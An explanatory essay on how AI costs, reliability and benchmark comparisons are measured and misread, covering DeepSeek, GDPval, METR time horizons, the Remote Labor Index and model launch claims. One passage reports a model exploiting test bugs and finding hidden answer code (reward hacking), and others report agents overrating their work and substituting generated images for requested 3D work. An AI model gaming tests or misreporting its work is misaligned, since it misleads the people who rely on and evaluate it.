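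The baseline was also wrong. Rai and Purnell's *What is China's DeepSeek* (2025) was more careful about the cost, reporting that DeepSeek had not fully detailed it and that it appeared to be a fraction of what rivals spent. It also reported that Meta and Microsoft had each committed to capital spending of $65 billion or more that year. That money mostly buys data centres, which train many models and serve customers for years. DeepSeek's run looks more than 11,000 times cheaper when compared with $65 billion, but it would be nine times cheaper than a rival training run costing $50 million, which is still impressive.

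Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost a record $589 billion in market value that day. Investors had several reasons to sell, including the quality of DeepSeek's models and the low prices it charged, so the misread figure can't explain the whole fall. The Nightly reported that analysts at the broker Bernstein wondered whether the figure left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek had already said in its paper that it did.

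Something similar happened later that year with R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* opened by giving the cost of training R1 as $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that this was in addition to the roughly $6 million for the base model. The $294,000 is about 5% of the combined training cost, and neither figure includes the cost of the research.

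### How much does the research cost?

Few companies publish enough to answer this, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their computing bills when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those bills with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. Denain and Wu work with the research group Epoch AI, which had already made a similar estimate for OpenAI.

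| Company | Research and development computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, its $5.576 million run would imply between $25 million and $58 million of spending on research computing, excluding salaries. This is a rough guide, because it is based on only three companies and the estimates are very uncertain. For example, MiniMax's share would fall to about 12% without a family of video models whose cost Denain and Wu had to guess.

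Some of the work that cost claims leave out happens near the end of training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a late stage in which engineers tried four learning rates, a setting that controls how fast a model changes as it trains. Each trial used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, for a total of about 37,000 GPU-hours, and three-quarters of those were used to test settings that the engineers did not keep. The Olmo team put the cost of its training at $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour, but emphasised elapsed time because a single dollar figure gives a poor picture of the resources used.

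DeepSeek's number is still a fair estimate of what a run would cost a company that already knew the recipe, though inventing the recipe cost much more. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works from the leaders could copy their results for a fraction of the original cost, so the number is useful for predicting how quickly a capability will spread.

### Outsiders overestimated Claude

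Outside estimates can be wrong too. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude had typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations (individual chip calculations) to train.

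Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 operations to train its Opus 4 models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, he roughly halved his estimate of the hardware involved. He also noted that Anthropic's statement referred only to "most" models, so its largest ones may well have used more than 10^26 operations.

An outsider who knew the exact number of operations still could not work out the cost precisely. Denain and Wu divide the operations by the speed a chip achieves in practice to get GPU-hours, then multiply by an hourly price. They assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their theoretical speed in the main stage of training and that a GPU-hour costs $1.50 to $3. With the chip they use, these assumptions put the cost of 10^26 operations between about $120 million and $560 million. Anthropic also uses other chips,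 so its cost could fall outside that range.

Anthropic has an interest in the subject too. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that laws in California and New York define frontier models using a threshold of 10^26 operations, and that Anthropic has argued since June that the threshold for large developers should be 10^25. Anthropic's disclosure supports that argument and makes the company look efficient. But Anthropic has the records and outsiders were guessing, so its statement is better evidence than their estimates.

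A company can spend little on a model's final training run and still have a large budget. Kaplan calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training use so much of it. Anthropic has begun to report how it divides its computing between uses, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If other companies did the same, outsiders would have more than three data points to rely on.

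### How fast do token prices fall?

Most customers pay for tokens rather than train models, and token prices have fallen steeply. But token prices alone don't reflect that today's models are also better. Epoch AI accounts for this by choosing a benchmark score that an earlier model achieved, then tracking the price of the cheapest model that can match it.

The table uses prices from Epoch AI's data, in dollars per million tokens. The last column converts each fall to a yearly pace.

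| Performance to match | First price | Later price | Time between | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on a coding test | $3.25 | $0.12 | 18 months | 9 times |
| GPT-3 on a general knowledge test | $60.00 | $0.07 | 34 months | 11 times |
| GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions | $37.50 | $0.12 | 21 months | 27 times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same science questions | $6.00 | $0.18 | 7.6 months | 260 times |

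Epoch AI fits a trend line through all the models in between, which gives a 40-fold yearly fall in the price of matching GPT-4's science score instead of a 27-fold one. Across all its benchmarks and scores, the yearly fall ranges from 9-fold to 900-fold, so a single rate for "the cost of AI" is only one point in that range.

The fastest rates deserve the most suspicion. The price in the last row fell 33-fold in under eight months, and the 260-fold annual rate assumes it would have kept falling at that pace for the rest of the year. Epoch AI warns that the steepest falls were recent and may not last. The score that a cheaper model has to match can also be low. GPT-4 answered 33% of the science questions correctly, but each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A company can therefore offer a small, cheap model that matches GPT-4 on this test but not at much else.

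Other researchers find slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which the cost of getting one correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of maths problems, but by a factor of only 3.2 a year on problems from a difficult school competition.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports still slower price declines. Token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or a little under threefold a year. The price of economy models halved every 1.10 years (a 1.9-fold fall each year), and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years (1.6-fold). Part of the difference from Epoch AI's figures is probably that Du tracks prices within a market tier, where the models also improve, while Epoch AI tracks the price of a fixed level of performance.

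### When a cheaper token makes a dearer answer

Air taxi companies could look cheap or expensive depending on whether they counted seat-miles or passenger-miles, and an AI model's price per token can mislead in a similar way. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for that text too. If a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens to answer a question, the answer costs one cent. If its successor costs $2 per million tokens but uses 20,000, the answer costs four cents. The company can truthfully announce an 80% cut in its token price even though customers now pay four times as much per answer.

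Agents can use even more, because an agent on a long task may reread its whole history at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the history ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the agent has read about 2.5 million tokens in total. Many companies offer a discount on text that the model has already processed, which reduces the extra cost but doesn't eliminate it.

The number of tokens needed for a task can also fall. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about an Epoch AI result, compares two OpenAI models on a set of university-level maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini produced 43 million tokens and got about 27% right. In December, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort matched that score with 5 million. Even if its tokens had cost three times as much, the test would have been about 65% cheaper. A blog is a weak source for exact figures, but the example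 shows how the price per token can rise while the cost of the job falls.

A price also may not reflect what the company spends. Epoch AI broke down Anthropic's 2025 finances using reporting by the technology news site The Information. Revenue was about $4.5 billion. Computing to serve customers cost about $2.7 billion, training cost another $4.1 billion, and total spending was about $9.7 billion.

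For every dollar that customers paid, Anthropic spent about 60 cents on the computing that served them and $2.16 in total. Its prices were well above the marginal cost of an answer but covered less than half of the total cost of the business. The company was already covering the cost of running its models, which is relevant to whether prices would jump if investors lost patience.

Competition also affects prices. Rai and Purnell reported that Chinese AI companies had been cutting prices in waves for a year and a half, in a price war that DeepSeek helped drive. Some of the cuts therefore probably came out of profit margins. Prices for models that anyone can download are a better guide to running costs, because any hosting company can offer the same model and undercut a rival that charges too much.

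### A hundred times cheaper, until someone checks the work

The most useful measure for an employer is the cost of a finished task. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this measure. It uses realistic assignments, such as writing a legal brief, from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. Experienced professionals and AI models did the same tasks, and other experts compared the results without knowing which came from a model.

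OpenAI reported that leading models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the experts. It said the comparison covered only the time the model ran and the fees for using it. Someone still has to write the request, check the result and fix it if it is wrong.

GDPval also estimated the time and cost when an expert checks the model's work. A professional took 404 minutes on average to complete a task, at a cost of $361. GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, took about four and a half minutes and cost less than a dollar. An expert took 109 minutes to check its work, at a cost of $86, and the work was good enough about 39% of the time.

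If the expert does the whole task by hand whenever the model's attempt fails, the expected cost is $307, which is 15% less than the $361 cost of the expert working alone. That total is $0.76 for the model, $86 for the check, and $220 for redoing failed work (a 61% chance of failure multiplied by $361).

| What the comparison counts for GPT-5 | Times faster | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own time and fees | 90 | 474 |
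| One attempt, a check, and an expert redoing failures | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| Repeated attempts, each checked, until one is good enough | 1.39 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o, an older model, produced work that passed only about one time in eight. An expert who checked its attempts and redid the failures took longer than one who worked without it.

The fee hardly matters in these results, since a free GPT-5 would only have lowered the cost from $307 to $306. A higher success rate would save much more, and models have improved a great deal since GPT-5. At 80%, the expected cost would be about $159, 2.3 times cheaper than the expert. But if someone still spent $86 checking each result, even a model that never failed would be only about four times cheaper than the expert. Further savings would require quicker checks, or enough trust in the model to check only a sample.

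Human work needs checking too, but GDPval includes the cost of checks only for the model's work. If an office spends $86 reviewing every piece of work, including the tasks that an expert redoes, the saving from using GPT-5 rises from 15% to about 20%, so including those checks doesn't change the result much.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a later study of the energy AI uses, also relies on GDPval's 220 public tasks. Its main analysis counts the energy and the cost of running the AI system for each attempt. A secondary comparison uses records of experts who worked with AI, including the time they spent prompting, monitoring, reviewing, correcting and waiting for the output. An employer's costs would be closer to those in the second comparison.

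### Ergo at a tenth of the cost

On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a model that anyone can download. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Whether Ergo is cheaper overall depends on how much each failure costs.

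Suppose, for illustration, that an Ergo attempt costs $0.10, an Opus attempt costs $1.00, and a programmer repairs each failure for $20. Ergo fails 35% of the time, so its expected cost per finished task is $0.10 plus 35% of $20, or $7.10. Opus fails 15% of the time, so its expected cost is $1.00 plus 15% of $20, or $4.00. Ergo therefore costs about 78% more per finished task, even though each attempt costs a tenth as much.

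| Cost of repairing a failure | Ergo | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| $2 | $0.80 | $1.30 |
| $4.50 | $1.68 | $1.68 |
| $20 | $7.10 | $4.00 |
| $100 | $35.10 | $16.00 |

The two cost the same when a repair costs $4.50, because Opus costs $0.90 more per attempt and fails 20 percentage points less often, and $0.90 divided by 0.20 is $4.50. A programmer paid $60 an hour earns that in four and a half minutes. If both attempts cost ten times as much, the break-even point would rise to $45, which is still four and a half times the price of an Opus attempt.

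This calculation favours Opus in one respect, because it assumes that the customer uses only one model. In some kinds of programming, automatic tests can catch a failure almost for free. The customer could then spend less than with Opus alone by trying Ergo first and sending only the failures to Opus. Model fees would be $0.10 plus 35% of $1.00, or $0.45. If Ergo failed every task that Opus fails, 15% of tasks would still need a programmer, and the total would be $3.45. If Opus did as well on Ergo's failures as on the whole test, only about 5% would need one, and the total would be about $1.50.

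Ergo compares less favorably when failures are expensive to spot. A mistake that reaches customers may cost far more than $20, and the bottom row of the table shows how quickly the gap widens. Amazon's figures are measurements, and its claim about the cost per attempt may be accurate. But to use them, a buyer also needs to know what a failure would cost in their own work.

### What has become cheaper

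Corrections like these change the size of the savings, but the underlying cost still falls. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers need about a sixth as much computing each year to reach the same capability. This outside estimate does not depend on any company's prices. Kaplan's account from inside Anthropic agrees in direction, attributing the low computing needs of recent Claude models to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

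DeepSeek-V3 supports the same conclusion even if its disputed training cost is ignored. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 53% of the PhD-level science questions correctly in May 2024, at $7.50 per million tokens. Seven months later, V3 answered 57% correctly at $0.48, about a sixteenth of the price. Anyone could run the same questions at that price, regardless of how much DeepSeek had spent on research.

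The best models have not become cheaper in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues find that much of the recent progress on benchmarks required more expensive models, so a customer who always wants the newest one may spend more each year. Customers whose needs stay the same get the savings. If prices fall sixfold a year, a job that needs $10 of computing now would need about 28 cents' worth in two years, but the expert who checks the result would still cost $86.

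## How far is an AI demonstration from dependable work?

The comparison of Ergo and Opus 5.5 shows that a model's failure rate can matter more to a buyer than its price. A demonstration reveals little about that rate, because it needs to go well only once. By late 2026 the best models could finish some software tasks that would take an expert a working week, yet they still made occasional mistakes on questions that most people answer in a minute. For well-defined software tasks, probably less than a year passes between the first model that succeeds half the time and the first that succeeds four times in five. That interval is longer and harder to measure for work that needs judgment.

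### One mistake in a hundred steps

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to repair a program or prepare a report, and a single mistake can ruin the result. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time, makes its mistakes independently and never corrects them. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The same arithmetic applies to Karpathy's nines of reliability.

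Real agents do better than this because they catch some of their mistakes. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can run the program, read the error message and try again. The table is for an agent that still gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and repairs some of those mistakes.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
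| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its mistakes can work for ten times as many steps, with the same chance of success, as one that repairs none. Repairing mistakes can therefore lengthen the jobs an agent can do as much as avoiding them. But an agent can only repair mistakes it notices, and these are easier to notice in programming, where a test fails, than in a business report, where a number misread from a chart looks much like a correct one.

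AI agents are often too optimistic about their own work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The researchers therefore added a second agent that opened the files, compared them with the client's instructions and sent the work back for revision. They report that this improved the results but don't say by how much.

### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

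Repeating a test shows whether a model's success was typical. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) consists of short questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 136 groups of four questions, and each group tests one skill with different names, wording or pictures. The researchers, who work at Google, asked 18 models every question six times. They then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a group four times.

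The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Small differences between models also grew. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by about seven percentage points on a single try and by 29 on the stricter measure.

If mistakes were independent, the top five models would have scored about 60% on the stricter measure. They did better because their mistakes clustered on certain questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. The rest came from questions it sometimes got right, which are the only ones where trying again can help. Asking another model may not help, because different companies' models often fail on the same question. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant.

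The exam overstates how often models fail at everyday requests, since the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. People who tried one question from each group, without a calculator or other tools, were right 91% of the time, less often than the best models. But people made most of their mistakes on arithmetic and logic, while 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images. A model can therefore be more accurate than an employee on average and still fail on tasks where the employer expected no trouble.

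### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

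Both figures are based on how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The people timed were new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new freelancer two hours. A colleague who knew the code might need less time.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, meaning it was expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. Depending on the task, a customer could therefore find GPT-5 completely dependable or useless.

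Horizons have lengthened very quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5, then the model with METR's best result, had a horizon of about five hours. Two and a half months later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which METR put at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally, because the tests contained few long tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but only four reliably.

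METR then added longer tasks and published new results in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. METR estimated most of the human times for the new tasks instead of measuring them, so the trend is clearer than any single value.

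Models' time horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a May 2026 METR report that put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. But METR (2026) found that the gap depends partly on the shape of the curve used to estimate the horizons. Other reasonable curves shorten recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and lengthen their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

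The table applies the largest of those adjustments to the May figures. It also extends both curves to 99%, assuming each falls smoothly with the logarithm of task length. The last column estimates how long the 80% and 99% horizons would take to reach the length of task that models now complete half the time, if all horizons doubled every 3.6 months.

| Chance of success | Task length, METR's curve | Task length, adjusted curve | Delay behind 50% |
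|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 7.8 hours | None |
| 80% | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 5 to 11 months |
| 99% | 44 seconds | 20 minutes | 16 to 36 months |

The bottom row is too uncertain to use as a measurement. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. If they do, a software task that models complete half the time today could become dependable within a few years. By comparison, one of Google's cars completed a perfect ride about six years before the public could ride in one without a driver.

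Some runs scored as successes are not real successes. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or breaks the task's rules to get a better score. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model found hidden source code that revealed the answer. Its estimated time horizon depended so heavily on how METR treated these runs that no single figure was reliable. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes.

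### Work without an answer key

A computer can check the answers to METR's original tasks but not the results of much paid work, so other researchers have used human judges. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with the company Scale AI, uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and count a project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good.

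When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240, while Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The best score had risen sixfold in nine months, but Fable 5 still fell short on five projects out of six. The researchers allowed it up to $150 per project and the other two models $50, because its tokens cost more.

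An earlier figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, covered only 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls had interrupted the test. Counting the other 22 as failures would have given 14.6%, so the missing projects could not have changed the ranking.

The choice of judge made a much bigger difference. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. On newer models it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.3%. It ranked the models correctly, but its pass rates were unreliable.

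In one project, for example, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a crude, misshapen 3D model. To spot the substitution, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, a kind of work AI agents are still weak at.

Time horizons don't fit the Remote Labor Index, because the models' success rates did not fall as projects took people longer. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they struggled to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A horizon measured on software therefore doesn't apply to an architect's or a composer's work.

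Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. This was a small test by one organisation, but that preference is a problem for any plan that relies on models to check themselves.

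METR's November update included a similar test that asked models to design an AI evaluation METR could use in its research. According to Faisal, METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. They rated the attempt by Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

Faisal also describes a calculation by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On the tasks that employees really assign, Naam put the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give roughly five and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam says the gap has about tripled since June. If that is right, models are improving more slowly on everyday work than on METR's tasks, and the delays in the table above are too short for such work.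 The comparison is rough because employees' requests differ from test tasks in many ways, including how clearly they state the goal.

Even on the Remote Labor Index, a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job, because each task comes with clear instructions and the files it needs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, still expect progress on such tests to go with real usefulness.

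### The developers who felt faster

People who use AI at work do not reliably judge how much it helps. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They recorded their own time. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

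METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and that the newly recruited ones took 4% less. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR thinks AI was probably saving more time than the trial measured, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it.

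Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR that they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Suppose a programmer has two tasks like that and eight others that take two hours either way. All ten would take 20 hours with AI and 56 by hand, so AI would save 64% of the time. If the programmer submitted only the other eight, the trial would show no saving. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part. Some programmers ran several agents at once and found it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

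Evidence from inside one AI company suggests that AI was having a large effect on research by late 2026. METR's staff studied Anthropic and concluded that its models' capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. They thought AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the change, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This does not contradict the trials, because they measured the time a programmer saves on a task and METR measured the pace of a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

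### 372 problems out of about 4,000

In mathematics, one success can be enough. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz writes in another post, *New Math from OpenAI*, that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

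If a new problem resembles the original 4,000, the model has roughly one chance in 11 (that 9%) of getting at least a partial result from a single prompt, and a smaller chance of solving the problem completely. If each attempt cost $100, the 372 results would have cost about $1,075 each, counting the failed attempts. A mathematician who saw only the 722 manuscripts could easily expect far too much from the next attempt. Repeated attempts might solve some of the problems that one prompt did not, so 9% is not a fixed limit.

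This doesn't make the theorems less valuable. A correct proof stays correct however many other attempts failed, and anyone can use it without running the model again. By contrast, a restaurant's robot chef has to succeed with every omelette. Mathematicians also fail at most of the open problems they try, and nobody publishes their success rates.

Readers need to know which proofs are correct. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company had found a sign error. The three preprints were 0.4% of the total. About 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, have computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its language, so a mathematician only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the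 original problem. Experts have to read the arguments in the other 400 or so papers. If each took 20 hours, that would be about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work for one person.

### Copies are cheap, but checks are not

AI should spread faster after a successful demonstration than cultured meat did, because working software can scale up much faster than a factory. Cultured meat companies have had to make their process work again in each larger tank, and Upside's two-litre bottles did not help it fill a 20,000-litre one. An AI company can copy a working model onto more chips, and each copy will work as well as the first. The company still needs enough data centres, but it doesn't have to solve the technical problem again at each size.

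Copying a model also spreads its weaknesses. If one employee misreads a certain kind of chart, colleagues will probably catch the error. But if every office uses a model that misreads such charts, the same error will appear in all of them, and checking with another copy won't catch it.

The shortage is then of people to check the work and put it to use. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the people who maintain the software, so only about 4% were marked as fixed. Some reports may have been recent, and some repairs may not have been recorded, so the real share could be higher. But a maintainer has to confirm each flaw, write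 a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else, and users are no safer until they install it. More copies of the model would lengthen the queue of unfixed flaws unless they also took over some of that work.

Companies also have to connect a model to their own records and decide what it may do without permission. Trust takes longer, because it requires a record of checked work. By the arithmetic RAND applied to road deaths, an employer needs about 300 checked results in a row without a serious mistake to be 95% confident that the model makes one on fewer than 1% of tasks. Each check took GDPval's experts 109 minutes and cost $86, so at that rate 300 checks would take about 545 hours and cost almost $26,000. A large company could recover the money within weeks by checking less afterwards, but a small one might never use the model often enough to do so. When the developer replaces the model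 with a new version, the employer has to repeat at least some of the checks.

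## Better than what? How are AI comparisons chosen?

An employer can check a few hundred results to learn whether a model meets the employer's standard. Announcements more often say that a model is better than something else, such as most law graduates, a rival's model or last year's version. The company usually chooses the comparison, and its choice can change the size of a lead or even reverse it while every number stays true. Mosa Meat could also choose its comparison when it measured its costs against the 2013 burger.

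### Which law graduates did GPT-4 beat?

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-4, had scored "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulation of the bar exam, which American law graduates must pass before they can practise. Tech Brew (2024) notes that a separate paper put the score at 297, enough to pass everywhere that uses the exam.

A percentile is the share of other test-takers who scored lower, so it depends on who else took the exam. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found that GPT-4's top-10% figure matched results from February sittings in Illinois. Most law graduates take the exam in July, and many February test-takers are retaking it after failing. Martínez recalculated the percentile for other groups.

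| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th percentile | not given |
| July test-takers | about 68th | about 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. If the question is whether GPT-4 would have passed, 297 is enough to answer it and nobody needs a percentile. Someone who wants to know how it compared with newly qualified lawyers needs the bottom row, where it was about average overall and poor at the essays, the part most like a lawyer's work. Martínez had to estimate the last two rows using statistical assumptions, so they are less certain. The researchers who first worked out GPT-4's percentile rejected the lower figure, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

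Two years later OpenAI measured a human baseline much more carefully, in GDPval. The professionals who did its assignments had 14 years of experience on average, so readers know whom the models are compared with. The baseline is still somewhat noisy, because only one professional completed each assignment, and two experts comparing that person's work with a model's agreed only about 71% of the time.

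The people in a comparison also need fair conditions. Those who took Humanity's First Exam had no calculator, and would probably have come closer to the best models with one. The choice of people can favour the machine more obviously, as when the human driver benchmark for robotaxis includes drunk drivers.

### Muse Wonder: state of the art, and 21 points behind

On October 12, 2026, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced two models, Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, and claimed "state-of-the-art performance on personal and professional agentic tasks". Artificial Analysis, which tests models from many developers, later scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, but these scores don't necessarily contradict Meta's claim.

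Meta backed its claim with 14 results comparing its two models with three rivals. *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, reports that one of Meta's models came first in seven. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led six of the others. Most of Meta's top scores came from Muse Wonder Full, which is available only to subscribers paying at least $50 a month for Meta's coding service. Muse Wonder, the version that other companies can build into their products, beat all three rivals in only four results.

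Meta's published results included the Intelligence Index, on which Muse Wonder Full came second. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, gives launch scores of 56 for Muse Wonder Full and 58 for Opus 5.5. If all these scores come from the same version of the index, as they appear to, the 21 points between Muse Wonder and Fable 5.2 break down as follows.

| Step | Points |
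|---|---|
| From Muse Wonder (44) to Muse Wonder Full (56) | 12 |
| From Muse Wonder Full (56) to Opus 5.5, the leader at launch (58) | 2 |
| From Opus 5.5 (58) to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November (65) | 7 |

More than half of the gap comes from testing the weaker of Meta's two models, and another third comes from a rival that was not yet on sale when Meta made its claim.

The choice of tests matters too, but probably less. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index as a weighted average of nine tests covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. About 60% of the weight goes to tasks a model carries out as an agent, and the rest to work such as answering factual questions and reading long documents. If Muse Wonder had matched Fable 5.2 on all the agent tasks, it would have needed to score more than 50 points lower on average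 on the other tests to finish 21 points behind.

Meta's biggest leads were on tests outside the index. One, MemoryBench, is Meta's internal test. Another, SWE-Marathon, measures work on long software projects, and Meta reported a score of 57.5 on it for Muse Wonder Full. The test's official leaderboard lists the model at 53.1, which is still first but only 1.8 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Meta's number would make that lead 6.2 points.

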